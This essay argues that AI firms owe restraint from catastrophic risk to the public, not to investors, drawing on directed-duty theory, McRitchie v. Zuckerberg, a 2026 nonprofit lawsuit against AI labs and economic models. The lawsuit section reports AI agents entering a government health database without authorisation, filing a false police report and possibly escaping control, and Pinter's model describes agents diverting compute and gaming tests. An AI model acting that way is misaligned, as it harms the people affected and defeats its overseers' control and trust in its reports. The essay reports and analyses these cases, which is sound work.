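Harm and wrong often occur together, as when a drunk driver breaks a cyclist's leg, but they are different. A person is harmed when their life goes worse, and wronged when someone fails to do what they owed that person. A baker who opens a better shop across the road from an old one may ruin its owner without wronging him. A doctor who reads a stranger's medical file out of curiosity wrongs the patient, even if the patient never finds out and loses nothing.

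A directed duty is a duty owed to a particular person, and breaking it wrongs that person. Michael Thompson's 2004 paper *What Is It to Wrong Someone?* distinguishes two forms of moral judgement. "She acted wrongly" compares one person's conduct with a standard, as "she drove badly" does. "She wronged him" connects two people and goes with two further claims, that she had a duty to him and that he had a right against her.

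Thompson also asks what two people must have in common before one can wrong the other, and he finds difficulties in every answer he considers. If they must share a legal system or customs, an AI firm in San Francisco might owe nothing to a farmer in Malawi. If being human is enough, as Prichard assumed about the duty not to hurt people's feelings, the farmer has as good a claim on the firm as a neighbour does. Most people would probably accept the second answer for a duty as basic as not killing.

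Stephen Darwall, in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), explains directed duties through the authority to make demands. In his example, a man is standing on a woman's foot. One reason for him to move is that the pain is bad, which any passer-by could point out. The woman can also demand that he move, because it is her foot and he has no business standing on it. If he ignores her, everyone may blame him, but only she can complain on her own behalf, ask for compensation or forgive him. The investor argument is like telling the man to move because his employer holds shares in the company where she works. That reason refers to neither her pain nor her authority.

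In *The Moral Nexus* (2019), R. Jay Wallace extends this idea to all moral obligations, arguing that for each one, someone has a claim that the agent comply. If the agent violates the obligation, that person has grounds for resentment, while onlookers have grounds only for indignation. Wallace's theory has trouble with duties that seem to be owed to no one, such as a duty not to destroy a great painting that one owns. But the case against the investor argument requires only that the duty not to kill people is owed to the people one might kill, which very few philosophers who believe in directed duties would deny.

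A duty can also protect one person while being owed to another. In a 1955 paper, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a man who promises a friend to look after the friend's elderly mother while the friend is away. If the man neglects her, she suffers, but Hart thought her son held the right to have the promise kept. Only the son could release the man from it. The investor argument puts the public in the mother's position. The funds hold the claim, and the public benefits if the funds enforce it.

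The mother also has claims on the man that do not depend on her son. For instance, he must not poison her, whatever he has promised anyone. Avoiding a catastrophe seems much more like not poisoning someone than like bringing them lunch.

### What a wronged person can do

When one person has a claim against another, three things usually follow. She can complain in her own name if he breaks his duty to her. She can waive the claim beforehand, as a patient does when she lets a surgeon cut her, or refuse to waive it. And if he breaks the duty without a waiver, he owes her an apology and, where possible, repair. Who holds these powers depends on whom AI firms owe their restraint to.

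| | If firms owe restraint to their investors | If firms owe restraint to the public |
|---|---|---|
| Standing to complain | Shareholders, and people whose pensions or funds hold shares | Everyone the firm endangers |
| Power to consent or refuse | Shareholders, by voting or through fund managers | Everyone the firm endangers, perhaps through political institutions |
| Claim to apology and repair | Shareholders, for what their portfolios lost | The injured and the families of the dead, for the injuries and deaths |

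Investors appear in the right-hand column too, because a catastrophe could kill them. In that column they have the same claim as anyone else, regardless of what they own.

On the investor argument, a person without shares could object to Ledger's run only as an outside analyst might, by telling the board it was a poor investment. Joel Feinberg's *The Nature and Value of Rights* (1970) describes Nowheresville, an imaginary place whose people are kind and often do what duty requires but have no notion of claiming anything from one another as their due, so it does not occur to them that they have a grievance when someone treats them badly. Feinberg thought they would lack something important, because being able to make claims is part of what lets people respect themselves and see themselves as anyone's equal. If AI firms held back solely for their investors' sake, the world might be very safe,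 but people without shares could not claim that safety as their due.

The power to consent matters more in practice. If Ledger owed its restraint to the funds that hold its shares, they could waive their claim by all voting for the run, and nobody else would have a claim. Ledger would also owe compensation only to the funds. If the run caused a disaster that killed many people but left the markets standing, and Ledger made good every portfolio loss, it would have met its whole obligation without paying the bereaved anything.

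### McRitchie v. Zuckerberg

A lawsuit against Meta's directors is a real example of this. James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder and well-known campaigner for shareholders' rights, brought it in the Delaware Court of Chancery. *Lawsuit Against Meta Invokes Modern Portfolio Theory To Protect Diversified Shareholders* (Alexander, 2022) describes his claim that the directors breached their duties by ignoring how Meta's operations affected its shareholders' diversified portfolios. Frederick Alexander runs The Shareholder Commons, a nonprofit that, according to *DE Chancery Confirms Fiduciary Duties are Firm-Specific* (2024), supported the case.

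In *Opinion Granting Motion to Dismiss*, the judge, Vice Chancellor Travis Laster (2024), set out McRitchie's reasoning. Directors owe duties to the corporation and its stockholders. Stockholders are investors, and prudent investors diversify, so the law must assume that a company's stockholders are diversified. Because diversified investors' returns roughly follow the economy, directors who serve them must run the company in whatever way is best for the whole economy. McRitchie was presenting the investor argument's fourth premise, that firms ought to serve their investors, as a rule of law, with portfolio value as the measure.

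McRitchie argued that Delaware law already worked this way, and that it should change if it did not. To make the change less drastic, he proposed trying the rule first on "systemically significant" corporations, whose operations have an outsized effect on the economy. Frontier AI firms would presumably be among them.

McRitchie also argued that Meta's directors had a conflict of interest. Mark Zuckerberg owned Meta shares worth about $67.6 billion. They made up 13.6% of the company's equity but gave him majority control, because most of them carried ten votes each. Institutional investors, by contrast, held 75% of the publicly traded shares. McRitchie wanted the court to make directors with so much of their wealth in Meta prove that their decisions were entirely fair. On his theory, directors who diversified their own holdings would escape this burden and the court would defer to their business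 judgement, even though diversifying would not change what Meta did to its users.

The evidence of harm in the case came mostly from news reports about leaked internal documents. According to these reports, Meta's research found that Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls, and the company took no action because young users were vital to its revenue. Drug cartels and human traffickers used its platforms, and in some cases Meta chose not to pay for the translation it needed to monitor trafficking. Staff knew that doubts about COVID-19 vaccines were rampant on the platforms and could severely damage society. Meta told shareholders it had spent $5 billion on safety, and McRitchie pointed out that it had spent more than $44 billion on share buybacks in 2021.

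Yet the injury he pleaded was to portfolios. As Laster quotes the complaint, the directors had "imposed [costs] on [the] diversified stockholders' investment portfolios".

In April 2024 Laster dismissed the case. A judge must take the plaintiff's factual allegations as true at that stage, so he was deciding whether the alleged conduct would breach the duties of Meta's directors. He held that it would not, because directors owe "firm-specific" duties, which means they serve stockholders as investors in that one company, not as owners of shares across the economy. He thought no Delaware court had said this before because it was so basic.

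McRitchie mainly argued that the firm-specific rule lets directors enrich their company while harming the economy. Laster was unimpressed, writing that "the plaintiff has rediscovered the concept of externalities" and comparing Meta to a factory that profits by polluting. He said lawmakers can respond to such harms by regulating the activity, taxing it or subsidising an alternative. He doubted that a new duty to diversified investors would do better, though he noted that a company's founders could write one into its certificate of incorporation. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) takes the ruling to mean that directors have no obligation to reduce externalities for the sake of diversified investors, and objects that its broad wording casts doubt on their freedom to do so voluntarily.

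### The people missing from the complaint

McRitchie's complaint describes much suffering, but the people who suffered have no claim in it. A girl whose eating disorder got worse on Instagram would matter to the case only if her illness lowered index fund returns. Her suffering and those returns could be very loosely connected. McRitchie's theory treats gross domestic product as a fair measure of diversified portfolios' performance over time, and if the girl's parents pay for a therapist, the fees add to GDP. The harm to a trafficking victim whose language Meta would not pay to translate probably makes very little difference to GDP in either direction.

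Suppose Meta had offered to reimburse every diversified shareholder for the losses its externalities had caused them, and carried on as before. It is hard to see what grievance would remain under McRitchie's theory. The girl and the trafficking victim could not have refused the offer, because under that theory the claim belongs to the shareholders.

McRitchie had to allege harm to stockholders because he was suing directors for breach of fiduciary duty. He may well have cared far more about the teenagers than about his returns, as his choice of examples suggests. Anyone shocked by the allegations is unlikely to be thinking about index funds. A complaint that described the same portfolio losses without mentioning the girls or the traffickers would have been much weaker as rhetoric, though no different in law.

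Under the investor argument, if directors breach a duty to investors by risking a catastrophe, everyone else is at best what Judge Benjamin Cardozo called "the vicarious beneficiary of a breach of duty to another". The phrase comes from *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928). Railway guards helped a man onto a moving train and knocked a parcel of fireworks from his arms. The fireworks exploded, and some scales at the other end of the platform fell on Helen Palsgraf. New York's highest court rejected her claim. Cardozo held that the guards might have been careless towards the man with the parcel, but that Palsgraf could not sue over a breach of duty to him. Philosophers still argue over whether he was right about Palsgraf, since one might think that railways owe some care to everybody on the platform, but his phrase fits the public's position under the investor argument even if he was wrong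 about hers.

### A lawsuit on the public's behalf

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) does not mention investors' portfolios. The plaintiffs begin with recent incidents in which AI agents acted without human direction, such as gaining unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and sending a false report to the Philadelphia police. They then cite the companies' own warnings of extreme devastation, "including the deaths of literally every human being on the planet".

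EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports that the nonprofits want the court to bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best at the time of filing. They also want it to stop the companies from letting AI systems run research into more capable ones. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the nonprofits call five practices unlawful, including AI systems improving themselves and the release of systems that can escape their developers' control, and argue that this conduct is a public nuisance. No court had ruled on these requests or claims by the following day.

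The suit alleges injuries to both the public and the nonprofits that brought it. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reported for the Associated Press that the plaintiffs accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with people's use of property such as computer systems. The plaintiffs also say they have had to divert money and staff from other planned work to deal with the threat.

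The second injury is probably there because a private plaintiff can sue under California's Unfair Competition Law only after losing money or property, a requirement voters added in 2004 through Proposition 64. In 2023, in the California Medical Association's case against the insurer Aetna, the state's Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this test by diverting its resources to counter a practice it opposes. So here too, a court counts the public's interests through a proxy rather than directly.

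However, the nonprofits' case depends much less on this proxy than McRitchie's did on his. They need their lost staff time only to bring the case, and can then argue that the companies' conduct is unlawful because of what it may do to everyone. McRitchie needed portfolio losses both to bring his case and to explain what the directors had done wrong. The remedy the nonprofits seek is also less tied to their own losses than McRitchie's was. If Meta had reimbursed them for their staff time, their main request, a halt to more capable systems, would still be unmet.

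A public authority does not need a proxy. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026 over the safety of ChatGPT, asking the court to "protect the citizens of this State" and to end what the complaint calls a dangerous public nuisance. A public nuisance is an interference with a right the public shares, such as the right to use a road. A private person can usually sue over one only if it has injured them in some special way, but officials need no such injury because they act for the public. This difference between officials and private people resembles Darwall's distinction between the blame that anyone may voice and the complaint that belongs to the victim, although Florida's attorney general speaks only for Floridians and not for people elsewhere who face the same danger.

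Florida later asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Bot Mutiny, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models after that motion and would not resume until it had more safeguards. It is unclear whether the company paused because of the motion.

Lawyers who spoke to the trade publication Law360 doubted that anyone could win such a lawsuit before a disaster, judging by its headline, "Sue To Stop AI Armageddon? Not So Fast". Courts are most comfortable with injuries that have already happened. The hospital system or police force that an AI agent has interfered with can point to the harm it suffered, but most of the people the nonprofits want to protect have not yet been harmed.

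### Whether risk alone can wrong someone

If Ledger goes ahead with its run, there is a 99% chance that nobody dies. If nobody does, it is not obvious that the firm has wronged anyone.

Suppose a man points a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers at a sleeping stranger's head and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty, and she never finds out. Nearly everyone would say that he wronged her. But nearly everyone would also say that a careful driver who passes her in the street the next day does nothing wrong, even though the driver very slightly raises her chance of death. Madeleine Hayenhjelm and Jonathan Wolff describe the difficulty this creates in a 2012 survey of the literature. If people had a right against every risk, hardly anyone could leave the house without violating it, but if they had a right only against harm, the man with the revolver would have violated no right.

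The probabilities cited in the AI debate are often closer to the revolver's than to the car's. The revolver has about a 17% chance of firing its bullet. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, a remark that Swenson notes and the nonprofits quote in their complaint. The comparison is rough, because Amodei was talking about AI in general, not one company's decision, and going badly could mean many things besides death. But nobody would accept odds below one in five as a defense of the man with the revolver.

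#### Risk and rights

Some philosophers hold that exposing a person to risk is itself a harm. Claire Finkelstein argued in 2003 that people have an interest in not facing danger, and that raising someone's chance of injury sets back that interest even if no injury follows. Stephen Perry disagrees, holding that a person who comes through a danger unhurt and never knew of it has lost nothing that matters to her.

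John Oberdiek's *Imposing Risk* (2017) offers an explanation that does not require the sleeping woman to have suffered an injury. Oberdiek argues that imposing a risk on people can diminish their autonomy by taking away options that would otherwise have been safe. If someone buries traps in a field, a person who wants to cross it loses the option of a safe walk, even if she gets across unharmed or decides to go round.

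This fits AI catastrophe better than it fits most risks. A person who learns about the traps can choose another route, but someone who learns about Ledger's run can't move anywhere that a catastrophe would not reach. That person has lost the option of living through the next decade without being part of the gamble. Investors similarly complain that they cannot diversify away from systemic risk, but they have lost a safe place for their money rather than for themselves.

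A sceptic might object that the sleeping woman could not have noticed any narrowing of her options. Oberdiek's defender can answer that autonomy depends on which options people have, whether or not they know about them or would use them. The harder problem is that the careful driver also makes the street a little less safe. Oberdiek therefore turns to contractualism to determine which risks people may impose.

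#### Risk and justification to each person

Contractualists hold that people must be able to justify their conduct to each person it affects. In T. M. Scanlon's version, set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an act is wrong if any set of principles that allowed it could reasonably be rejected by somebody. Scanlon compares people's objections one by one, so a million people's mild headaches cannot together outweigh one person's death.

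Risk makes this comparison difficult. One approach is to give full weight to the objection of whoever will end up dead. Elizabeth Ashford pointed out in 2003 that this would rule out air travel, since aeroplanes occasionally crash onto people on the ground, and no passenger's loss from staying at home compares with death. Other contractualists, including Johann Frick in a 2015 paper, prefer to assess each person's prospects beforehand and discount that person's objection by how unlikely the harm is. Most people face a tiny risk from cars and aeroplanes and benefit a good deal from them, so they have little reason to reject a principle that allows careful driving and flying.

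Ledger's run fails the same test. Each of about eight billion people would face an extra one-in-a-hundred chance of death. Shareholders have the most to gain, and the diversified funds would gain 0.3%. A person who gains nothing from the run can reasonably reject a principle that lets Ledger impose that risk on her for someone else's return. The verdict could change if the run were also expected to lead to medical discoveries that would lower her own chance of dying by more than one percentage point. Contractualism therefore does not forbid every dangerous AI project, but it does require that developers be able to justify the risk to each person they endanger, and a rise in the share price would not usually be enough.

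The theory has a weakness that is clearest in catastrophes. A run with a 1% chance of killing everyone gives each person a 1% chance of death, and so does a lottery that is certain to kill 80 million people chosen at random from eight billion. If all that matters is how each person's prospects look beforehand, the two are equally objectionable, but most people would see an important difference between them, even if they disagree about which is worse. Because contractualists of this kind don't add up objections, they also have trouble explaining why endangering everyone is worse than endangering one person by the same amount.

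#### Risk and consent

The most demanding answer is that nobody may impose a serious risk on people without their agreement. This explains why the man with the revolver would have done something much less bad if the woman had been awake and willing, and why it matters that test pilots volunteer. On this view, people can also object to AI development without relying on anyone's estimate of the odds.

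Real consent also requires people to know what they are agreeing to. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has argued that nobody can give informed consent to advanced AI, because its developers cannot predict or explain what it will do. The Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs also claim that the companies do not fully understand their own systems, though they don't put their case in terms of consent.

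Unanimous consent is impossible in practice, because among eight billion people at least one would refuse almost any proposal, including proposals to make AI safer. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick considered getting round this problem by letting people act without others' consent as long as they compensated them afterwards. Everyday life depends on such arrangements. Drivers, for example, carry insurance partly so that they can compensate people they harm.

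Compensation is a poor remedy for death, and nobody would be left to receive it after extinction. Even after a smaller disaster, there may not be enough money to compensate the victims. The nonprofits cite Anthropic's November 2026 filing with US securities regulators, in which the company warned that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for the entire insurance industry to underwrite. If nobody could repair the damage afterwards, it matters much more whether people agreed to the risk beforehand.

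Political decisions may be the closest available thing to consent. Elected legislatures regularly expose citizens to risks that some reject, such as nuclear power stations, and many people think a fair vote makes this acceptable. In a message about the lawsuit that Sommer (2026) reposted, Public Citizen appeals to this idea by describing the aim as preserving "humankind's ability to decide for itself how this technology shapes our future". An American law would still leave out most of the people at risk, because they cannot vote in American elections. But it would have a better claim to represent the public than a shareholder vote, where a person's say depends on how many shares they own.

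### Whether consequentialists need any of this

Consequentialists, who judge acts only by how good or bad their results are, may think that talk of claims and standing complicates a simple matter. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which seems enough to condemn Ledger's run without asking who owed what to whom. They might add that directed duties are awkward to apply in the cases that matter here, where a great many people each face a small part of a large danger.

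This is a serious and long-debated objection to the theory of directed duties. But it does not help the investor argument, because consequentialists such as Mill count everyone's losses, not only investors'. In the Meta case, a consequentialist has to count the girls' misery in full, even if no investor loses money.

She might still use investors' losses as an indicator of harm when she has no better information, as a doctor uses a patient's temperature. Its reliability depends on how closely portfolio values track what happens to people. Relying on it would be strange at Ledger, where the safety staff have already estimated the danger to human life directly.

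Consequentialists also have reasons to let people complain and refuse. In the last chapter of *Utilitarianism*, on justice, Mill said that when someone has a right to something, society ought to protect that person's possession of it, for the sake of general utility. People who live with a danger often notice it first and have the strongest motive to report it, so a society that gives them standing to object will probably suffer fewer disasters than one that relies on fund managers to spot dangers.

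The real dispute is over risks that come with large benefits. Suppose Haven's staff expect a new run to save 100 million lives by speeding up medical research, but it carries the same 1% chance of killing everyone. Counting only people now alive, a consequentialist should favour the run, because the expected death toll is 80 million, which is 20 million fewer than the number of lives saved. Someone who believes in directed duties can object that the people facing the risk never agreed to it, and that most of them would not be saved by the medicine.

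## When taking the risk pays investors

Consequentialists and believers in directed duties disagree about Haven's life-saving run, but both begin by counting the people who might live or die. A board that cared only about its investors' portfolios would count money instead, and could disagree with both. Such a board would still avoid some catastrophic risks, because diversified investors lose more from them than they gain from any one firm taking them. The investor argument's third premise implies that this is true of catastrophic risks in general, but it is false of some.

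### Two thresholds

Let *G* be what investors stand to gain from a risky step, such as an early release, and *p* the chance of catastrophe that the step adds. Let *L* be the total loss a catastrophe would cause to everyone, in money, and *s* the share of that loss that falls on investors' portfolios. Investors who look only at portfolio value should want the firm to refrain when

*p × s × L > G*

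This restates the earlier inequality for a single fund in dollars, for all investors together, and adds *s* to show how much of the damage falls elsewhere. An impartial cost-benefit test counts the whole loss, whoever bears it. If the step has no benefits apart from investors' gain, the impartial test favours refraining when

*p × L > G*

Suppose, with invented figures, that Ledger is considering a step that would gain investors $1 trillion, and that a catastrophe would cost the world $200 trillion. If *s* is 0.3, investors would bear $60 trillion of that loss. On self-interest alone, they should refuse the step only if it adds more than a 1 in 60 chance of catastrophe, about 1.67%. By the impartial test, Ledger should refrain if the added chance is more than 1 in 200, or 0.5%.

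| Added chance of catastrophe | Investors' gain | Expected loss to portfolios | Expected loss to everyone | Better for portfolios | Better on the impartial test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | $1 trillion | $0.24 trillion | $0.8 trillion | Go ahead | Go ahead |
| 1% | $1 trillion | $0.6 trillion | $2 trillion | Go ahead | Refrain |
| 2% | $1 trillion | $1.2 trillion | $4 trillion | Refrain | Refrain |

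At 1%, investors come out $0.4 trillion ahead on average. Everyone else gains nothing and loses $1.4 trillion on average, so people as a whole are $1 trillion worse off. The gap between the two thresholds depends only on *s*. If investors bore the whole loss, the thresholds would be the same, and if they bore a tenth of it, their threshold would be ten times the one for people as a whole.

A share of 0.3 is not especially low. If a slump cut every kind of income equally, investors' share of the loss would roughly match capital's share of national income, which economists often put at 30% to 40% in rich countries. Most of the remaining loss would be wages, including those of people who also own stock.

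The gap is wider for the firm itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that firms have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Diversified investors bear some of the costs that the firm escapes, but not all of them.

### When serving investors requires harm

When the risk is between 0.5% and 1.67%, the investor argument is a reason to go ahead, although people who use it generally present it as an additional reason for caution. If firms ought to serve their investors, and portfolio value is the measure of investors' interests, then Ledger's directors would fail in their duty by refusing a 1% risk, since refusing costs investors $0.4 trillion on average. The argument therefore not only permits the directors to endanger other people for profit but obliges them to, just as Kant's shopkeeper would have to start overcharging children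 if that became profitable enough.

Roy Shapira and Luigi Zingales described a real case of profitable harm in a 2017 paper. For decades, DuPont released a toxic chemical used to make Teflon, and the pollution eventually cost the company around a billion dollars. Using internal documents that came out in court, Shapira and Zingales ruled out ignorance, bad luck and bad governance as explanations. Given reasonable guesses about the chance of getting caught, polluting had been the best choice for the company, although it was very harmful to society. A universal owner would have had a financial reason to object only to the harm that reached its other holdings.

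Investors can also protect their money without protecting anyone else. Suppose they could spend $0.1 trillion to harden banks and stock exchanges, cutting their loss in a catastrophe from $60 trillion to $20 trillion. At a 2% risk of catastrophe, they would expect to lose $0.2 trillion from Ledger's step without this protection, but to gain $0.5 trillion with it, after paying for the work. Other people's expected loss would still be $2.8 trillion, but investors would no longer have a reason to prevent it.

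A rights-based view may forbid the step even when it passes both tests. At 0.4%, investors gain $0.76 trillion on average and everyone else loses $0.56 trillion. The step passes the impartial test because investors could compensate everyone else and still keep $0.2 trillion, but the test does not require them to do so. Someone who gets nothing from the step could still object that Ledger is risking her life for other people's profit. Theories differ on how small the risk must be before that objection loses its force, and a strict consent view would set the limit lower than contractualism would.

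### Benefits that investors do not receive

So far only investors have benefited from the step, but in practice other people can benefit too. A new AI model might help researchers find a cheap medicine that saves patients far more than it earns for any company. If *B* is the benefit to everyone else, then under the impartial test the firm should refrain when *p × L* exceeds *G + B*, while investors still compare their own loss with *G* alone.

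If *B* is $4 trillion in Ledger's case, the impartial threshold rises to 2.5% ($5 trillion divided by $200 trillion), while the investors' threshold stays at 1.67%. At a 2% risk, investors would block a step with total benefits of $5 trillion and an expected loss of $4 trillion. They are now too cautious, because they would receive a fifth of the gains but bear three-tenths of the losses. In general, investors are too bold when their share of the gains is larger than their share of the losses, and too cautious when it is smaller.

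Investors won't necessarily be too cautious about a particular risk, even if most of the benefits of AI go to other people. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators had captured only about 2% of the total benefit of new technology in the United States since the Second World War, with most of the rest going to consumers. But a particular risk can benefit the firm a lot and the public very little. If Ledger skips six months of safety testing, patients may get a medicine six months earlier, or no earlier at all if a rival was about to release a similar model. Ledger could still gain a great deal by taking the rival's customers. A diversified investor who owns shares in both firms would gain much less from this, which counts in the investor argument's favour.

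*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) gives a different reason for excessive caution. It models a sudden leap in AI that makes the economy richer but leaves ordinary investors with a smaller share of it. In the main example, total consumption rises by 50% while the typical household's share halves, so the household consumes 25% less than before. The household can't fully insure itself by buying AI stocks, because founders and early backers hold much of the valuable equity privately. It may therefore prefer to block AI development that would benefit society overall.

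AI agents wrote nearly all of this paper, and Chen warns in the preface that the result about blocking development is wrong as stated. It holds only if the model leaves out the risk of extinction. The result is therefore a reason to think investors could be too cautious about losing their place in the economy, which is not the danger the investor argument is about.

### The floor on losses

A portfolio bought without borrowed money cannot be worth less than zero. This limits how much any catastrophe can matter to an investor who looks only at portfolio value.

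Suppose that the $60 trillion in Ledger's example is everything investors own, and that the catastrophe is ten times as bad, with a total loss of $2,000 trillion. This lowers the impartial threshold from 0.5% to 0.05%, but investors would still accept any risk up to 1.67%, because they can't lose more than they own. In the notation above, *s* has fallen from 0.3 to 0.03.

Total economic ruin and human extinction would both reduce a portfolio to zero. If every company failed and every bond became worthless, but most people survived, they could grow food, raise children and perhaps rebuild. Extinction would end all of that. Yet an investor guided solely by portfolio value would have no reason to spend even a dollar to bring about ruin instead of extinction.

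The same thing happens in models of share prices. In Chen's model, extinction is a state in which shares pay nothing, so a higher chance of it lowers the weight on the states in which they pay something. Any other event that permanently ended all dividends would affect the price in the same way. Chen adds in the preface that it would be cleaner to treat consumption after extinction as undefined than as zero, which seems right because there would be no consumers left.

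Supporters of the investor argument tend to rely on the size of the disaster, but once a disaster is large enough to wipe out investors' entire stake, only a lower *G* or a higher *p* can make them more careful.

### Investors who act separately

The inequality treats investors as a single decision-maker. In practice, thousands of funds decide separately, and a risk that is bad for them as a group may still be worth taking for each fund.

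In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) builds an economic model of this problem. Firms give computing capacity to AI agents, which may divert some of it to tasks their owners never authorised, such as scoring well on a test without doing the work the test was supposed to measure. The more capacity agents divert across the economy, the more likely a disaster becomes that destroys part of everyone's output. Investors consider this risk when deciding how much AI capacity to buy, but each treats the probability of disaster as fixed because one investor's purchases barely affect it. As a result, investors can buy too much in total, in which case a small coordinated cut would leave people better off.

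Less AI is not always better in the model. Pinter gives a two-sector example in which the market invests too little in one sector. Using more AI to make consumer devices makes software scarcer and more valuable, so AI agents in the software sector spend more of their capacity on useful work, and total diversion falls. When Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible figures for the simpler one-sector economy, their central estimates implied fairly little diversion and little added danger from the shared risk.

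The investor argument still has this difficulty even if those estimates are right. If a pension fund refuses to finance Ledger, another investor may provide the money, and the fund would then give up its share of the gain without reducing the danger. Alex Friedman's compact partly addresses this, since funds that act together can affect *p* in a way that one fund can't.

Competition between firms can cause the same problem. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies two players racing to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work people can. In earlier models of technology races, a player who failed could lose at most what it had invested. Tan adds a catastrophe that ruins both players, whichever of them causes it, and finds that the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect when they deploy.

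Taking the risk can pay investors if a rival would take it anyway. Suppose, as a simplified case, that a firm's rival will deploy if the firm waits, and that deployment has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe whoever does it. The firm faces the same 5% chance of ruin either way, but deploying first also gives it a 95% chance of a $1 trillion prize, while waiting gives it nothing. Deploying first is therefore worth $0.95 trillion more in expectation, however terrible ruin would be. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which players deploy at an expected loss, and finds that this region grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

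This result depends on the rival going ahead anyway. Tan cites a 2025 study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint can be stable before a race begins if the danger outweighs the advantage of going first. The result also doesn't hold for an investor with equal stakes in both firms, who gains nothing from one beating the other and so weighs the catastrophe rather than the prize. Similarly, Tan finds that sharing the prize between the players can end the rush. This is probably the best argument for relying on universal owners, but they would need influence over every serious competitor, including foreign firms and private ones controlled by their founders.

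### Investors would die too

A supporter can reply that the argument so far counts only investors' financial interests. A catastrophe that killed everyone would also kill investors and their children. No sane shareholder would accept a 1.67% chance of death for a slightly larger pension, so investors' interests as a whole justify far more caution than their financial interests alone.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) calculates how much caution a purely selfish concern for survival would justify. He starts with the value that US government agencies place on an American life in safety decisions, about $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's annual output per person of about $85,000. Because the payment would protect decades of life, people could spread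 it over the ten or twenty years in which the danger might arrive, at between 5% and 10% of income a year, before accounting for how well the spending works.

The model then adds that allowance. A typical person divides their income between consumption and reducing the risk of extinction. If they survive the dangerous period, they enjoy the rest of their life. They should keep spending on safety until the last dollar buys a reduction in risk worth exactly one dollar of lost consumption. If *m* is the fraction of income they spend on safety, this works out as

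*m* / (1 − *m*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 times what the average American consumes in a year. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 0.018, so the person should spend about 1.8% of income. Jones regards these as low estimates.

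In the main version of the model, the risk is 1% over ten years and spending could eliminate at most half of it. Spending a whole year's output would achieve half of that reduction, lowering the risk to 0.75%. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade. Since nobody knows the true values, Jones also ran 10 million simulations, with the risk anywhere from 0% to 2%, the value of life from $5 million to $15 million, and wide ranges for the other unknowns. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%, generally because the risk was tiny or the spending hardly reduced it.

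These results give no weight to future generations, so they are good evidence that selfish people should want much more spending on AI safety. But the model measures what people's lives are worth to them and leaves out their shares. For a woman with $100,000 in a pension fund, a 1% chance of extinction lowers her expected savings by $1,000, while avoiding that risk is worth $100,000 to her by Jones's method. A fund manager who looked only at her portfolio would count a hundredth of what she has at stake.

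The same comparison can be made for a whole country. The companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, were worth about $70 trillion at their peak in October 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *'Doesn't answer the big questions'*). That is about 2% of the value of the lives of some 340 million Americans, which come to about $3,400 trillion at $10 million each. For a catastrophe that kills people on a large scale, a share of 0.3 therefore probably makes the investor argument look much stronger than it is.

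So the reply shows that investors have a strong prudential reason to prevent extinction, but they have it because they are alive, not because they invest. A cleaner with no savings has the same reason, and a student with sixty years left to live probably has a stronger one than an elderly billionaire. A supporter who relies on this reason has to measure investors' interests by their welfare instead of the value of their portfolios, and no fund can determine its shareholders' welfare from its accounts. The reason also applies only to catastrophes that would affect the investors themselves.

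Valuing one's own life doesn't guarantee caution either. In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones asked what one-off risk of extinction would be worth taking if AI raised economic growth from 2% to 10% a year. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Under two common assumptions about that rate, the highest acceptable risk is 4.9% or 1.9%. If AI also halved death rates, so that people lived to 200 on average instead of 100, the limits would rise to 29.0% and 26.5%. Someone who expects to die of cancer may reasonably take a gamble that a healthy person would refuse. The model also implies that rich people should be less willing to gamble than poor people, because they have comfortable lives to lose.

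The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner get a much stricter limit. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), they calculate that a benevolent planner would accept an immediate one-off risk of extinction only if it were below 0.28%. In *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), they also argue that fear of extinction is an unreliable motive for preventing it, because people who think humanity may not last become more impatient and so have less incentive to invest in prevention.

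### The market reaction of 14 September 2026

Share prices might seem to show more directly what investors want. On Saturday 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in AI development on safety grounds, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Elon Musk soon agreed. When markets reopened on Monday, AI companies' shares fell around the world, Choe (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier*. The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026) gives figures for chip companies.

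| Shares | Change on 14 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI | −10.7% |
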